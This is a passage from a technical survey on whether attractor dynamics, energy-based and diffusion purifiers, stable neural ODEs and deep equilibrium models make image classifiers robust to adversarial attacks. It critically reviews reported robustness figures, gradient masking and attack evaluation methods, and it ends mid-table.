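Iuzzolino, Singer and Mozer (2019), in *Convolutional Bipartite Attractor Networks*, built networks that fill in missing parts of an image by settling, usually in about 50 steps. When they used the known pixels only as a starting state, the network's state drifted away from them, so they clamped those pixels, holding them fixed while the network settled. Clamping suits images with missing parts, but the network can't correct a clamped pixel that an attacker has altered. They did not test the networks against adversarial attacks.

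Given handwritten digits with a third of the pixels hidden, the network filled in both the missing pixels and the label, which was correct for 87.5% of test images. A version trained only to label complete images reached 98.5%. When doubling the resolution of photographs from a standard test set, the network reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 34.2 decibels, compared with 32.2 for simple interpolation and 37.5 for a feedforward network. Symmetric weights give the network its energy function. On handwritten characters, a version without them cycled through 2 to 10 states and drew extra strokes, but on CIFAR-10 the two versions did about equally well.

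The network in *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2026) starts with the corrupted image. It compresses the image into a list of values, rounds each one to −1 or +1, lets several recurrent layers settle, and turns the result back into an image. The task was to recall one of 50 to 500 stored photographs of 96 × 96 pixels from the STL collection. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, about ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. With 100 stored images, the network's mean squared error after a PGD attack was 0.006, compared with 0.125 for a modern Hopfield network and 0.130 for a predictive coding network.

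These attacks were weaker than their size suggests, because Lin and colleagues computed all of them on a separate feedforward autoencoder. Nobody searched for images that fool the attractor network itself, and the rounding step would hide its gradients from a simple attack. Removing the recurrent layers gives better evidence about whether settling corrects errors. With 50 stored images and heavy random noise, the network did just as well without these layers. With 500 images, the error was 0.31 without them and 0.11 with them, so settling clearly corrected errors when the network stored many images. This test covered only random noise and masked columns.

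The paper also proves that one retrieval step never increases the distance between two states, but this property cannot explain the error correction. Suppose two stored images a and b are both fixed points of the step, and m is a blend on the straight line between them. The step cannot move m farther from a or farther from b, and the only point that satisfies both conditions is m itself. Every blend is therefore a fixed point too, even one very close to a or b, so neither image can attract all the states around it. The correction presumably comes from something outside the proof, such as the rounding step, which can turn a difference of 0.002 into a difference of 2.

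### An energy inside every classifier

A purifier also has to work on photographs that nobody stored, so it needs an energy function for images in general. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that an ordinary classifier can supply one. It gives each class y a score f_y(x), and only the differences between scores affect the class probabilities. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, so the overall level of the scores is free for another use. They defined the energy as

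E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

and trained one network both to classify images and to give real ones low energy. This joint energy-based model, or JEM, reached 92.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The same architecture trained only to classify reached 93.6%. Training was unstable, and runs regularly diverged and had to start again with other settings.

Grathwohl and colleagues attacked JEM with PGD after 0, 1 and 10 Langevin steps. With no steps, JEM was already noticeably more robust than the ordinary classifier, so energy training helped even without descent. Ten steps helped further, but JEM was still less robust than adversarially trained networks at many perturbation sizes.

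Running the descent for more steps raised JEM's accuracy on attacked images, but it stayed low. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, tested JEM on images that PGD had generated to fool its classifier, without accounting for the descent. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, JEM classified 9% of them correctly without descent, 13% after 10 steps and 24% after 1,500. Meanwhile, its accuracy on clean images fell to 76%, because a long descent on JEM's energy oversaturates the images.

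### Fifteen hundred steps

Hill and colleagues blamed the garish pictures on how people trained such models. They switched from a fast optimiser to a slower one during training, which gradually made the results of long descents look as natural as those of short ones. They trained the energy network without labels and the classifier without any adversarial images. Because each descent is random, they averaged the classifier's scores over 150 parallel descents from the same image.

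There was almost no robustness up to 100 descent steps, but it then rose gradually and levelled off at around 2,000. At 1,500 steps, accuracy on clean images was 84.1%, down from 95.3% for the bare classifier, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.9%. The bare classifier scored 0% under PGD. In the same comparison, Mądry's adversarially trained network scored 45.8%, and the best adversarially trained network scored 62.5%. A single cleaning of 100 images took about 13 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

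One of their explanations is the basin argument with a time limit, in which the image loses its perturbation while it is still in the region of its class. The other is chaos, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an attractor. They gave two nearly identical images exactly the same noise and found that the distance between the images grew exponentially. So at best, the descent brings a clean image and its attacked copy to different points that the classifier labels the same.

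Chaos stops an attacker from computing useful gradients. They counted this as an advantage, but this kind of robustness is gradient masking, which solvers for neural differential equations can also cause.

### What the first attacks missed

An attacker needs to know how a change in the original image alters the cleaned one. Differentiating one Langevin step gives the matrix

I − (τ²/2)H

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the energy. An exact attack multiplies 1,500 of these matrices. Standard software stores every intermediate result, and on a 16-gigabyte graphics card it ran out of memory soon after 150 steps. Hill and colleagues therefore used an approximation called BPDA, which runs the real descent forwards but pretends on the way back that the descent left the image unchanged.

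In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) removed the memory problem by storing only the sequence of images and recomputing each step when the attack needs it, which roughly doubles the running time. The attack broke the defence, which Hill had co-designed.

There was a second obstacle. The original energy network used leaky ReLU, an activation made of two straight pieces. Its energy landscape consists of flat facets joined at sharp folds, so H is zero almost everywhere and the product of all 1,500 matrices is simply I. Even the exact gradient then contains no information about the descent, because everything that bends the image's path happens at the folds. Du and colleagues retrained the energy network with a smooth activation, which has useful second derivatives. They tested it and two diffusion purifiers,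 which the next part describes, on 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

| Purifier | Steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy model, smooth activation | 1,500 | 85% | 50% | 6% |
| DiffPure (continuous diffusion) | 100 | 93% | 86% | 42% |
| Discrete diffusion | 100 | 91% | 76% | 35% |

The 6% score is for the network retrained with a smooth activation. The original network scored 54% under BPDA in their tests. The smooth activation may account for a few points of that drop, but probably not for the rest. An energy landscape with flat facets is unlikely to provide real robustness.

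Randomness in the descent makes robustness harder to measure, because an attacker has to average gradients over many descents to find a direction that works in general. With 100 attack steps, 20 descents per step and 1,500 updates per descent, attacking one image takes three million Langevin updates. A full experiment on the energy model took Du and colleagues four and a half days on twelve small graphics cards.

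Random errors can also make an attack look too strong. Suppose that a purifier gets an image right in 95% of descents. If the attacker tries up to 100 versions of the image, checks each with one descent and stops at the first wrong answer, the attack will appear to succeed 99.4% of the time even if its changes have no effect. Du and colleagues avoided this by saving the final attacked image and averaging over 50 new descents. The same check raised DiffPure's measured robust accuracy under an earlier attack, *DiffAttack* (2023), from 47% to 62%.

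### Diffusion purifiers

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and people mostly use it to generate pictures from pure noise. At each noise level, its denoising direction serves as −∇U, so the model amounts to a series of energy landscapes that become more detailed as the noise decreases. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a fixed amount of noise to the suspect image and then removes it. The number of steps is set in advance, so the image does not settle in the strict sense.

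*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys what the image shows. A short calculation suggests how tight this trade-off is. A change of 8/255 of the brightness range in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74 times that range. Suppose someone knows both the clean image and the perturbation, and has to decide from a noisy copy whether the perturbation is there. If the noise has a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range, the best possible test is right more than 99.9% of the time. Cutting that to 69% would take a standard deviation of 1.74 times the range. So noise that leaves the picture recognisable cannot by itself hide a full-size perturbation, and the denoiser has to remove what the noise does not hide.

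Cleaning images by energy descent seems to do less than its designers hoped. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion-based purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers they will use. It concluded that purifiers rely on randomness to evade the attack and have little ability to remove the perturbation. Keeping the random numbers secret has practical value, but it protects in a different way from an attractor that corrects errors.

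Robustness also depends less on the number of steps than it would if it came from gradual descent. *ADBM* (2024) varied the number of steps in DiffPure. With a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, cutting the steps from 100 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 90% to 69% and robust accuracy from 46% to 31%. With a sampler that adds no noise during denoising, robust accuracy was 41.2% after 100 steps and 41.4% after one, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. A single step is one pass through a feedforward denoiser, so this result agrees with the distillation experiment in Section 4, where feedforward students matched the robustness of settling networks.

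DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fallen with almost every new attack. It was 71% in 2022, when its designers tested it using approximate gradients. *DiffAttack* reported 47% in 2023, *ADBM* 46% in 2024, and Du and colleagues 42% in 2026. The classifiers, test images and samplers varied, so the one-point difference between *DiffAttack* and *ADBM* means little. On ImageNet at 4/255, Du and colleagues found 22% where the original evaluation had found 41%, though they used only 100 images. An accuracy of 42% on CIFAR-10 is still far better than the complete failure of the undefended classifier, but it is slightly below what adversarial training achieved in 2017, and DiffPure needs much more computation per image.

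BPDA fails badly on diffusion purifiers, as the table shows, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a plausible reason. BPDA treats the defense as if it left the image unchanged, which is a fair approximation for blurring or compression but not for a diffusion purifier, which alters even clean images substantially. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of these purifiers, and instead uses 200 steps of PGD, averaging each over 20 random runs.

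Attackers are also not limited to small changes in each pixel. An attack called DiffBreak uses smooth, low-frequency changes that look natural, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. In *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak reduced the robust accuracy of both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0.0%. The purifier that *TARO* proposes was substantially more robust. *PurSAMERE* (2026), another recent purifier, uses fixed random numbers that the attacker knows, which makes its robustness much easier to measure. Its reported robust accuracy is 69%, but the attack used BPDA, and an attack with exact gradients could lower that figure considerably.

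Longer attacks can also lower the figures. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on images of web pages like those an AI agent sees while shopping online. Continuing the attack to 180 steps lowered one purifier's score by another 15 percentage points and a second one's by 2.5, on a sample of only 20 pages. With changes of up to 128/255, enough to turn any page almost uniformly grey, decisions were still right 30% of the time with the first purifier and 35% with the second. Unless guessing does about as well, even this attack failed to find the most damaging changes.

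### Spurious attractors as new images

A purifier has to clean new images, so one that moved every input to a training image would be of little use. It needs energy minima at images it never stored, and in a Hopfield network those would count as spurious attractors.

Suppose that a diffusion model fits its K training images x₁, …, x_K perfectly. At noise level σ, its energy is then, up to a constant,

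E(x) = −σ² log Σₖ exp(−‖x − xₖ‖²/2σ²)

This energy has nearly the same form as the modern Hopfield energy in Section 3. With two training images, it has two valleys as long as the noise level σ is less than half the distance between the images. Above that, the valleys merge into one at the images' average. As σ falls to zero, the bottom of each valley approaches one training image. A model that fit the training images perfectly would therefore only reproduce them, so anything new that a model generates comes from an imperfect fit.

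*Memorization to Generalization* (2025) tracks how diffusion models change as the training set grows. Models trained on few images reproduce them. With more images, the model can no longer store each one separately, and spurious valleys appear, which match no training image. With many more, it generates new images freely. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) shows the same sequence in a toy example, where 2 training points produced valleys at those points. The first spurious valleys appeared at 9 points, and with many points all the samples lay close to the shape the data came from. The 2025 papers report the same sequence for models trained on real image collections.

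Whether such a valley is a fault depends on the task. A memory asked for a particular item fails if it returns a blend, such as a mixture state in a Hopfield network, but an image generator fails if it returns only stored items. *Memorization to Generalization* calls spurious states a positive sign of early generalisation and suggests that they may persist in large models such as Stable Diffusion. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a later thesis on the same work, adds that it does not prove that spurious states drive generalisation. A valley that matches no training image can also correspond to a nonsense image, and its energy does not distinguish this from a sensible new one.

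Purifying a corrupted image requires energy valleys broad enough to absorb the perturbation and numerous enough to keep a new image recognisable. An attractor network that generalises to new images has no list of stored patterns to compare its valleys with, so researchers lose the most direct way of checking its contents.

### The cleaned image as evidence

A purifier produces an image that a person can inspect. If the system labels a dog as a cat, the cleaned image helps locate the error. If it now shows a cat, the purifier changed the content, but if it still shows a dog, the classifier failed on an apparently clean image. A single feedforward classifier produces no such intermediate image to check.

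The cleaned image is weaker evidence of what the camera captured. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they rarely restore the original image. More often, they smooth the perturbation into a consistent change. A sharp, natural-looking result may therefore contain details that were not in the original. DiffPure also handles changes in colour poorly, according to its designers.

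Energy is not a reliable way to detect adversarial images either. Hill and colleagues found that adversarial images had only marginally higher energy than natural ones. JEM's energy did help to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from other kinds of image. Given one CIFAR-10 image and one picture of a house number, JEM assigned the lower energy to the CIFAR-10 image 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the steepness of the energy landscape at each image instead distinguished the two correctly 83% of the time. Neither figure is strong evidence of how well these measures would detect an attack whose objective includes the energy.

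Disagreement between repeated descents may be more useful to an inspector than any single cleaned picture. Hill and colleagues found many images whose label varied between batches of about 10 descents but was consistently right with about 150. Such an image lies near a border, and the spread of the classifier's scores shows this. A consistent label is less informative, because an attacker who optimises over many descents is trying to make the wrong label consistent too.

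## Neural differential equations designed to settle

Purifiers settle in the space of images, whereas a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, can settle inside the classifier, operating on features that earlier layers have extracted. Several groups have designed these equations so that a perturbed image ends near the same state as the original. They reported robust accuracies of 62% and 83% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, but other attacks and a closer look at the numbers undermine both figures.

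### Depth as time

In a residual network, or ResNet, each layer adds a correction to its input:

h ← h + f(h)

If each layer adds only a small fraction of the correction and the number of layers grows to match, the layers merge into a continuous path:

dz/dt = f(z)

Chen and colleagues introduced neural ODEs in 2018. In the usual classifier, ordinary layers turn the image into a starting state z(0), a numerical solver follows the differential equation until a fixed time T, and a last layer turns z(T) into class scores. The image sets only the starting state, as in a Hopfield network. But the solver stops at T whether or not the state has stopped changing, so a neural ODE settles only if it is designed to settle.

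Continuity alone does not guarantee robustness. Some researchers hoped it would help because two paths of this equation can never cross, which limits where a perturbed state can go. Kang gives a simple counterexample, f = 0, where the paths don't cross but the state never moves, so the perturbation reaches the output unchanged.

*Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) attributes the vulnerability of ResNets to their large steps. But a large step amplifies errors more than the exact solution only for some equations. Under dz/dt = −3z, the exact solution shrinks an error to 5% of its size in one unit of time, while a single ResNet step of size 1 doubles it and reverses its sign. Under dz/dt = z, the exact solution multiplies the error by 2.72 and the ResNet step only by 2.

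Designers therefore turned to Lyapunov stability, which means that for any distance δ there is a distance ε such that two states starting within ε of each other stay within δ forever. Asymptotic stability also requires the distance between them to shrink to zero. A linear equation dz/dt = Az is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. Neither kind of stability requires ε to be large enough to cover a realistic attack.

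### A stable network that beat adversarial training

Huang and colleagues' network from Section 1, SONet, gave the idea a demanding test. Each of its blocks has two sets of units, x and z, which follow

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

where σ is an increasing activation function and γ is a small amount of damping. The two weight matrices are mirror images with opposite signs, a structure called skew-symmetric. Without σ and γ, activity passes back and forth between x and z while its total size stays constant. An error keeps its size too, so this design stops errors from growing but relies on the damping to remove them.

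Huang and colleagues prove stability for positive γ, but they set γ to zero in their experiments. Their proof also ends with a bound on the size of one state, whereas the theorem concerns the distance between two states. These are equivalent in a linear system but not in a nonlinear one.

They trained the networks on ordinary images and compared them with a ten-layer ResNet trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. The best result came from SOBlock, a ResNet with only its first layer replaced by the stable block. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks changing each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8/255. The number after PGD is the number of attack steps.

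| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

Against PGD-20, SOBlock beat the adversarially trained network by 17 points, and it was 15 points more accurate on clean images. In the last two columns, SOBlock does worse than the adversarially trained network. SPSA estimates a useful attack direction from the network's outputs on randomly changed images, without using its gradients, so it should do less damage than PGD. It does less against the TRADES network but far more against SOBlock, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

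### What the solver contributed

Huang and colleagues traced the masking to the solver. Their default solver, DOPRI5, computes each step at two levels of accuracy and uses the difference to estimate its error. If the estimate exceeds a set tolerance, it retries with a smaller step. A change to the image can therefore change the steps the solver takes as well as the state. At the loosest tolerance, the solver's first step ended at time 0.262 at the start of a PGD attack and at 0.244 after 1,000 attack iterations.

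They then put the stable block into a larger ResNet and varied the solver. With DOPRI5, the network had 71.20% accuracy under PGD-20. With two fixed-step solvers, its accuracy under the same attack was 0%, although its clean accuracy was still above 92%. The accuracy of a neural ODE without the stable structure also fell, from 42.69% with DOPRI5 to 0% with fixed steps.

The fixed-step solvers covered the whole path in a single step, so one could object that they followed the stable equation too crudely. But if accurate solving made the network robust, a tighter tolerance should have helped. When Huang and colleagues tightened DOPRI5's tolerance a hundredfold, accuracy under PGD-1000 fell from 63.20% to 46.20%. (Of the two other adaptive solvers, one showed a similar decline and the other no steady trend.)

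The solver is probably not the whole explanation, because the Carlini–Wagner attack also uses gradients that pass through it and brought SOBlock down to 0%. PGD used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a network is very confident, while the Carlini–Wagner attack uses the gap between class scores. Overconfidence may therefore have protected SOBlock from PGD as much as the changing steps did. In either case, PGD failed to find damaging perturbations that existed.

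### An equilibrium near every image

Kang's network, SODEF, comes closer to an attractor network. SONet's equation need not have a separate attractor for each class, whereas SODEF's training places the features of clean images near stable equilibria. It adds three penalties to the usual classification loss:

- The first keeps f(z(0)) small, so that a clean image's features hardly move.
- The second makes the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of f's partial derivatives, negative, so that each feature pulls itself back after a disturbance.
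- The third makes each diagonal entry larger in size than the rest of its row combined, so that the influence of other features can't overcome that pull.

If every diagonal entry meets the last two conditions, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. The penalties only encourage this on average over the training images.

SODEF also fixes the weights of the last layer so that the ten class directions point as far apart as possible, with about 96° between any two. Equilibria of different classes should then lie far apart, which leaves room for larger basins.

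Kang proves that not every feature vector can be a stable equilibrium. If f is zero throughout a region, its slope there is also zero, so nothing pulls a disturbed state back. The equilibria must therefore have gaps between them, and on a line an unstable point always lies between two neighbouring stable ones. For this reason, SODEF requires only that features lie near an equilibrium.

The paper reports gains under PGD of up to 44.02 percentage points on MNIST, 52.54 on CIFAR-10 and 18.91 on CIFAR-100 over TisODE, an earlier neural ODE that penalises movement of the state. The gains in its tables are smaller, at 43.43, 51.79 and 15.53 points. The CIFAR attacks were fairly crude. Each pixel could change by about 5/255, and each PGD step moved it by the full amount, so the search tried only three values per pixel.

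### The jump between T = 5 and T = 10

Kang also ran AutoAttack on a version trained without adversarial images, with the total change to each image limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5. The result depended almost entirely on how long the equation ran. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, overall and under three of AutoAttack's four components. APGD is an improved version of PGD, and FAB is a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image.

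| T | Clean | APGD | FAB | Square (black-box) | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.05 | 8.59 | 95.05 | 80.30 | 3.34 |
| 7 | 94.92 | 73.05 | 94.92 | 81.30 | 24.22 |
| 8 | 95.10 | 92.41 | 95.10 | 80.86 | 80.16 |
| 10 | 95.02 | 92.67 | 95.02 | 85.55 | 82.81 |

This jump could come from real robustness, since the equation needs time to erase a perturbation. It could also come from gradient masking, because an equation that shrinks perturbations shrinks gradients by the same factor. If errors fade as e^(−2t), that factor is about 22,000 at T = 5 and nearly 500 million at T = 10, and gradients that small can get lost in rounding errors.

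The results of the individual attacks suggest gradient masking. At T = 5, FAB failed on every image, although the full AutoAttack fooled the network on nearly all of them, so FAB must have been following useless gradients. At T = 10, the black-box Square attack did more damage than APGD, which has full access to the network. High accuracy under Square is also weak evidence of robustness at this perturbation size, because a CIFAR-100 network without any ODE layer kept 84.52% accuracy under Square and 0.00% under the full AutoAttack. When the gradient attacks fail, AutoAttack therefore has little left that can lower the accuracy.

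Images made to fool a plain ResNet lowered SODEF's CIFAR-10 accuracy at T = 5 to 34%, compared with 55.59% when PGD attacked SODEF directly. Kang names gradient masking as a possible reason. A simplified version with a linear equation showed no such reversal, and it also allows a comparison of SODEF's two main ingredients. These are accuracies under direct PGD attack, in per cent:

| | Trainable last layer | Fixed, spread-out last layer |
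|---|---|---|
| No ODE | 2.6 | 20.5 |
| Stable linear ODE | 5.6 | 29.2 |

The spread-out last layer accounts for most of the improvement, and it works without settling. The stable equation adds 3 points with an ordinary last layer and almost 9 with the fixed, spread-out one.

Croce and colleagues found that SODEF slightly weakened an adversarially trained network (Section 1). RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, shows the same for a stronger one. With SODEF added, the network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Including attack images made against the original network in the test lowered this to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that the original network scores without SODEF. In Kang's own transfer test, the network with SODEF had scored 73.38%, so the result depended heavily on which transferred images were used.

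### Starting in the wrong basin

Even a perfectly stable equilibrium corrects only states that start in its basin. The equation

dz/dt = z − z³

has attractors at +1 and −1 and a border at 0. Suppose that they stand for cat and dog, and that the feature extractor turns a clean picture of a cat into z(0) = 0.8. If a small change to the picture moves this to 0.3, the equation repairs the damage. If the change moves it to −0.1, the state settles at −1, and stability now protects the wrong answer.

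The feature extractor is an ordinary feedforward network, and nothing in the equation limits how far the extractor moves the features. Kang tested the equation separately from the extractor by perturbing the features directly with a one-step attack of size 0.5. Accuracy was 59.9% with SODEF, 18.5% with an ordinary neural ODE and 0% without an ODE layer. So the stable equation probably corrects some errors in its starting state, but an attacker who edits the image can use the extractor to produce larger errors.

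### Designing the basin

Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, object that SODEF and ASODE, a 2022 successor whose equation can change over time, attach an equilibrium to each clean image, when a classifier needs one basin for the whole class. They also criticise designs that make the entire space flow to a single equilibrium, because this squeezes the classes together.

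Their network, Zubov-Net, tries to make each class's basin coincide with the region where the classifier chooses that class. It uses a theorem by Zubov about functions W that are 0 at an attractor and rise to 1 at the edge of its basin. If W also satisfies

dW/dt = −Φ(z)(1 − W)

where Φ is positive everywhere except at the attractor, then the region where W is below 1 is exactly the basin. For example, dz/dt = z³ − z has an attractor at 0 whose basin runs from −1 to 1. The function W = z² is 0 at the attractor and 1 at both edges, and it satisfies the equation with Φ = 2z².

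Zubov-Net learns one such function per class, and the class with the lowest W is the answer. During training, one loss penalises violations of Zubov's equation, and another pushes the basins apart. If the first loss reaches zero, Luo and colleagues prove that no change to the image shorter than

ε* = (1 − W) / (L₁L₂)

can move the state out of the correct basin. Here W is the correct class's value at the clean image's features, L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, and L₂ is that of W. This formula brings the extractor into the guarantee. If W = 0.5, L₁ = 10 and L₂ = 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.05, compared with 1.74 for a full 8/255 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image.

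The proof has a gap. Luo and colleagues define W as 1 − exp(−V), where V comes from a neural network. V is finite everywhere, so W never reaches 1. Under this definition, the region where W is below 1 is the whole space for every class. Two attractors can't both attract the whole space, so the loss can't reach zero and the guarantee never applies. Their training algorithm can still sample a boundary at a chosen value of W, but the theorem does not cover that version.

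The experiments are hard to interpret because the main attacks were weak. Under PGD at 8/255, Zubov-Net kept 59.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an undefended ResNet kept 52.48%. Doubling the perturbation limit to 16/255 lowered the ResNet's accuracy by only half a percentage point. On RobustBench, an ordinary network scores 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. Zubov-Net kept 6.84% accuracy, compared with 4.32% and 3.31% for two earlier stable designs. Combined with TRADES, an adversarial training method, it reached 25.81%, while the best of three adversarially trained networks without Zubov-Net scored 25.13%. Any benefit from the basins is small compared with that of adversarial training.

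Two of their other tests suggest that stronger or longer attraction does not help. A variant that pulled states towards the attractor about twice as fast was less accurate on clean images and under every type of perturbation tested. Running the equation five times as long lowered average accuracy on perturbed images from 67.05% to 65.26%. Replacing the adaptive solver with fixed steps lowered accuracy by less than two points, so the kind of solver masking seen in SONet does not explain these scores. Each training pass took about twice as long as for the plain ResNet, and classification took 1.8 times as long.

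In *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) build the stability condition into the equation instead of penalising violations. They pass an arbitrary neural equation through a projection layer that makes a learned Lyapunov function satisfy a variant of Zubov's equation. The basin is then known exactly and need not be convex. They tested the method on nonlinear dynamical systems with one stable equilibrium at the origin. A classifier would need several such basins, as well as a bound on its feature extractor.

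### Measuring sensitivity along the path

Instead of prescribing basins, one can measure how much the equation magnifies a small error on the way to T. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

λ = (1/T) ln M

where M is the largest factor by which a tiny change in the starting state can grow by time T. An error that grows tenfold over 10 units of time has λ = 0.23, and a negative λ means that all tiny errors shrink.

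Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, calculated this exponent at every point on a grid for networks that separated two interlocking half-moons of points in the plane. High exponents formed a ridge that closely followed the decision boundary, both in a network with one fixed equation and in one that switched between five. Plots of the exponents over different time intervals showed that the networks mostly straightened the curved boundary early on and moved the classes apart later.

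Such a map makes the computation easier to inspect, but it depends heavily on the time interval. The cat-and-dog equation dz/dt = z − z³ shows why:

| Starting state | λ at T = 2 | λ at T = 5 | λ at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, almost on the border | +1.00 | +0.65 | −0.62 |
| 0.5, well inside the basin | −1.00 | −1.58 | −1.79 |

At T = 10 both starting states have negative exponents, although a push of slightly more than 0.01 would send the first to the wrong attractor. The exponents are negative because the state has had time to settle, and the contraction near the attractor outweighs the early growth. The exponent at T = 2 still shows that the first state is sensitive to small pushes.

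Kuehn and Wöhrer added a penalty on large exponents to the training loss, and likewise got better results when it covered only the early part of the path. When they penalized the whole path, the trajectories mostly got shorter, the last layer offset this by magnifying the smaller differences, and the decision boundary hardly moved. Penalizing only the first 2 of 10 time units removed the ridge around the centre and widened the band of uncertain predictions, while the network still separated the two classes. The early penalty also takes less computation, which grows with the square of the interval covered.

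They conclude that this improves adversarial robustness, but they report no accuracy under attack. A wider band of uncertainty could help a system flag suspicious inputs, but it does not necessarily move the line where the label changes, on which robust accuracy depends. They leave image classifiers to future work. An image has thousands of input values, so nobody can draw the full map, but one can still calculate the exponent for a single image.

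## Deep equilibrium models under attack

The neural ODEs in Section 6 stop at a fixed time, whether or not the state has settled. A deep equilibrium model, or DEQ, has no stopping time. Its hidden state z* is by definition a solution of

z* = f(z*; x)

where x is the image and f is one block of layers. A last layer turns z* into class scores. The image stays clamped, because x enters f at every update.

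Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced DEQs in 2019, after noticing that networks with the same weights in every layer tended towards a fixed point as they got deeper. A DEQ solves for that point directly. Training one takes no more memory than training a single layer, but it does take more time. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) reports that early DEQs were 2.5 to 3 times slower than comparable feedforward networks.

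Attacks have shown that a DEQ does not absorb small changes to its input image, even if its fixed point is an attractor. They have also shown that its robustness is unusually hard to measure.

### Finding a fixed point

The simplest way to find z* is to repeat the update until the state stops changing. Most DEQs use a faster root solver, which searches for a state where f(z; x) − z is zero. Broyden's method, for example, uses its previous steps to estimate how this difference changes with z, then moves to the state where the difference should be zero.

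An update may have no fixed point, or several. The update z ← z + x has none unless x is zero, in which case every state is a fixed point. The tanh unit from Section 1, z ← tanh(2z + x), has three fixed points when x = 0.01. Repeating the update from z = 0 leads to the attractor near +0.96. Broyden's method, a root solver, also starts at 0 but reaches the unstable fixed point, −0.01, on its second step and stays there. A root solver can therefore return a state that is not an attractor.

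A DEQ has exactly one fixed point per image if f is a contraction (Section 1), but ordinary layers don't guarantee that f is one. The normalisation step in a standard image DEQ divides a group of values by their standard deviation, which can magnify differences by a factor of about 300 when the values are nearly equal.

Sato and Iiduka removed that division, limited the size of the weights, scaled down the activations and averaged each block's output with its input. With suitable settings, the model provably converges. It ran up to 4.75 times faster than the standard version on CIFAR-10, with a minor loss of accuracy. (Monotone DEQs, which Section 8 covers, guarantee a fixed point in another way.)

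### How far the fixed point moves

Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state, and B the matrix with respect to the image, both taken at the fixed point. If a small change dx in the image moves the fixed point by dz, then both sides of the equation must change equally:

dz = J dz + B dx

Solving for dz gives

dz = (I − J)⁻¹ B dx

This is the matrix form of the factor 1/(1 − a) from Section 1. If the change in the image pushes the state along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, the fixed point moves 1/(1 − λ) times as far as the push. This factor is only 0.53 for λ = −0.9 but 100 for λ = 0.99, even though the fixed point is stable along that direction. Stability under repeated updates requires every eigenvalue to have an absolute value below 1. Low sensitivity also requires the eigenvalues to stay well away from +1.

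The eigenvalues of J can also understate sensitivity, because a trained J is rarely symmetric. For example, a model with two units could have a J whose only nonzero entry is a weight of 10 from the second unit to the first. Both eigenvalues are zero, and any error in the starting state disappears after two updates. Yet a change to the image that directly shifts only the second unit, by 0.01, shifts the first unit's settled value by 0.1.

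A large (I − J)⁻¹ does not by itself make a DEQ fragile, since B may be small. The simplest model in *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) has the update y ← Γ₁x + Γ₂y. With Γ₁ = 0.1 and Γ₂ = 0.9, the model magnifies each push tenfold, but its output still equals its input, as it would with Γ₁ = 1 and Γ₂ = 0. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that in this linear case, gradient descent with small enough steps keeps I − Γ₂ invertible and reaches the best linear fit to the data. The trained model is then exactly as sensitive as that fit, however large the inverse is.

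Nonlinear DEQs can be far more sensitive than their update suggests. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, give the example of

y ← y − η(xy − 1)

which settles at 1/x for x between 0 and 1 if η is also between 0 and 1. The update is smooth everywhere, but 1/x becomes very steep near zero. Starting from y = 0 with η = 0.5 and x = 0.01, the output and its slope develop as follows:

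| Updates | Output | Slope with respect to x |
|---|---|---|
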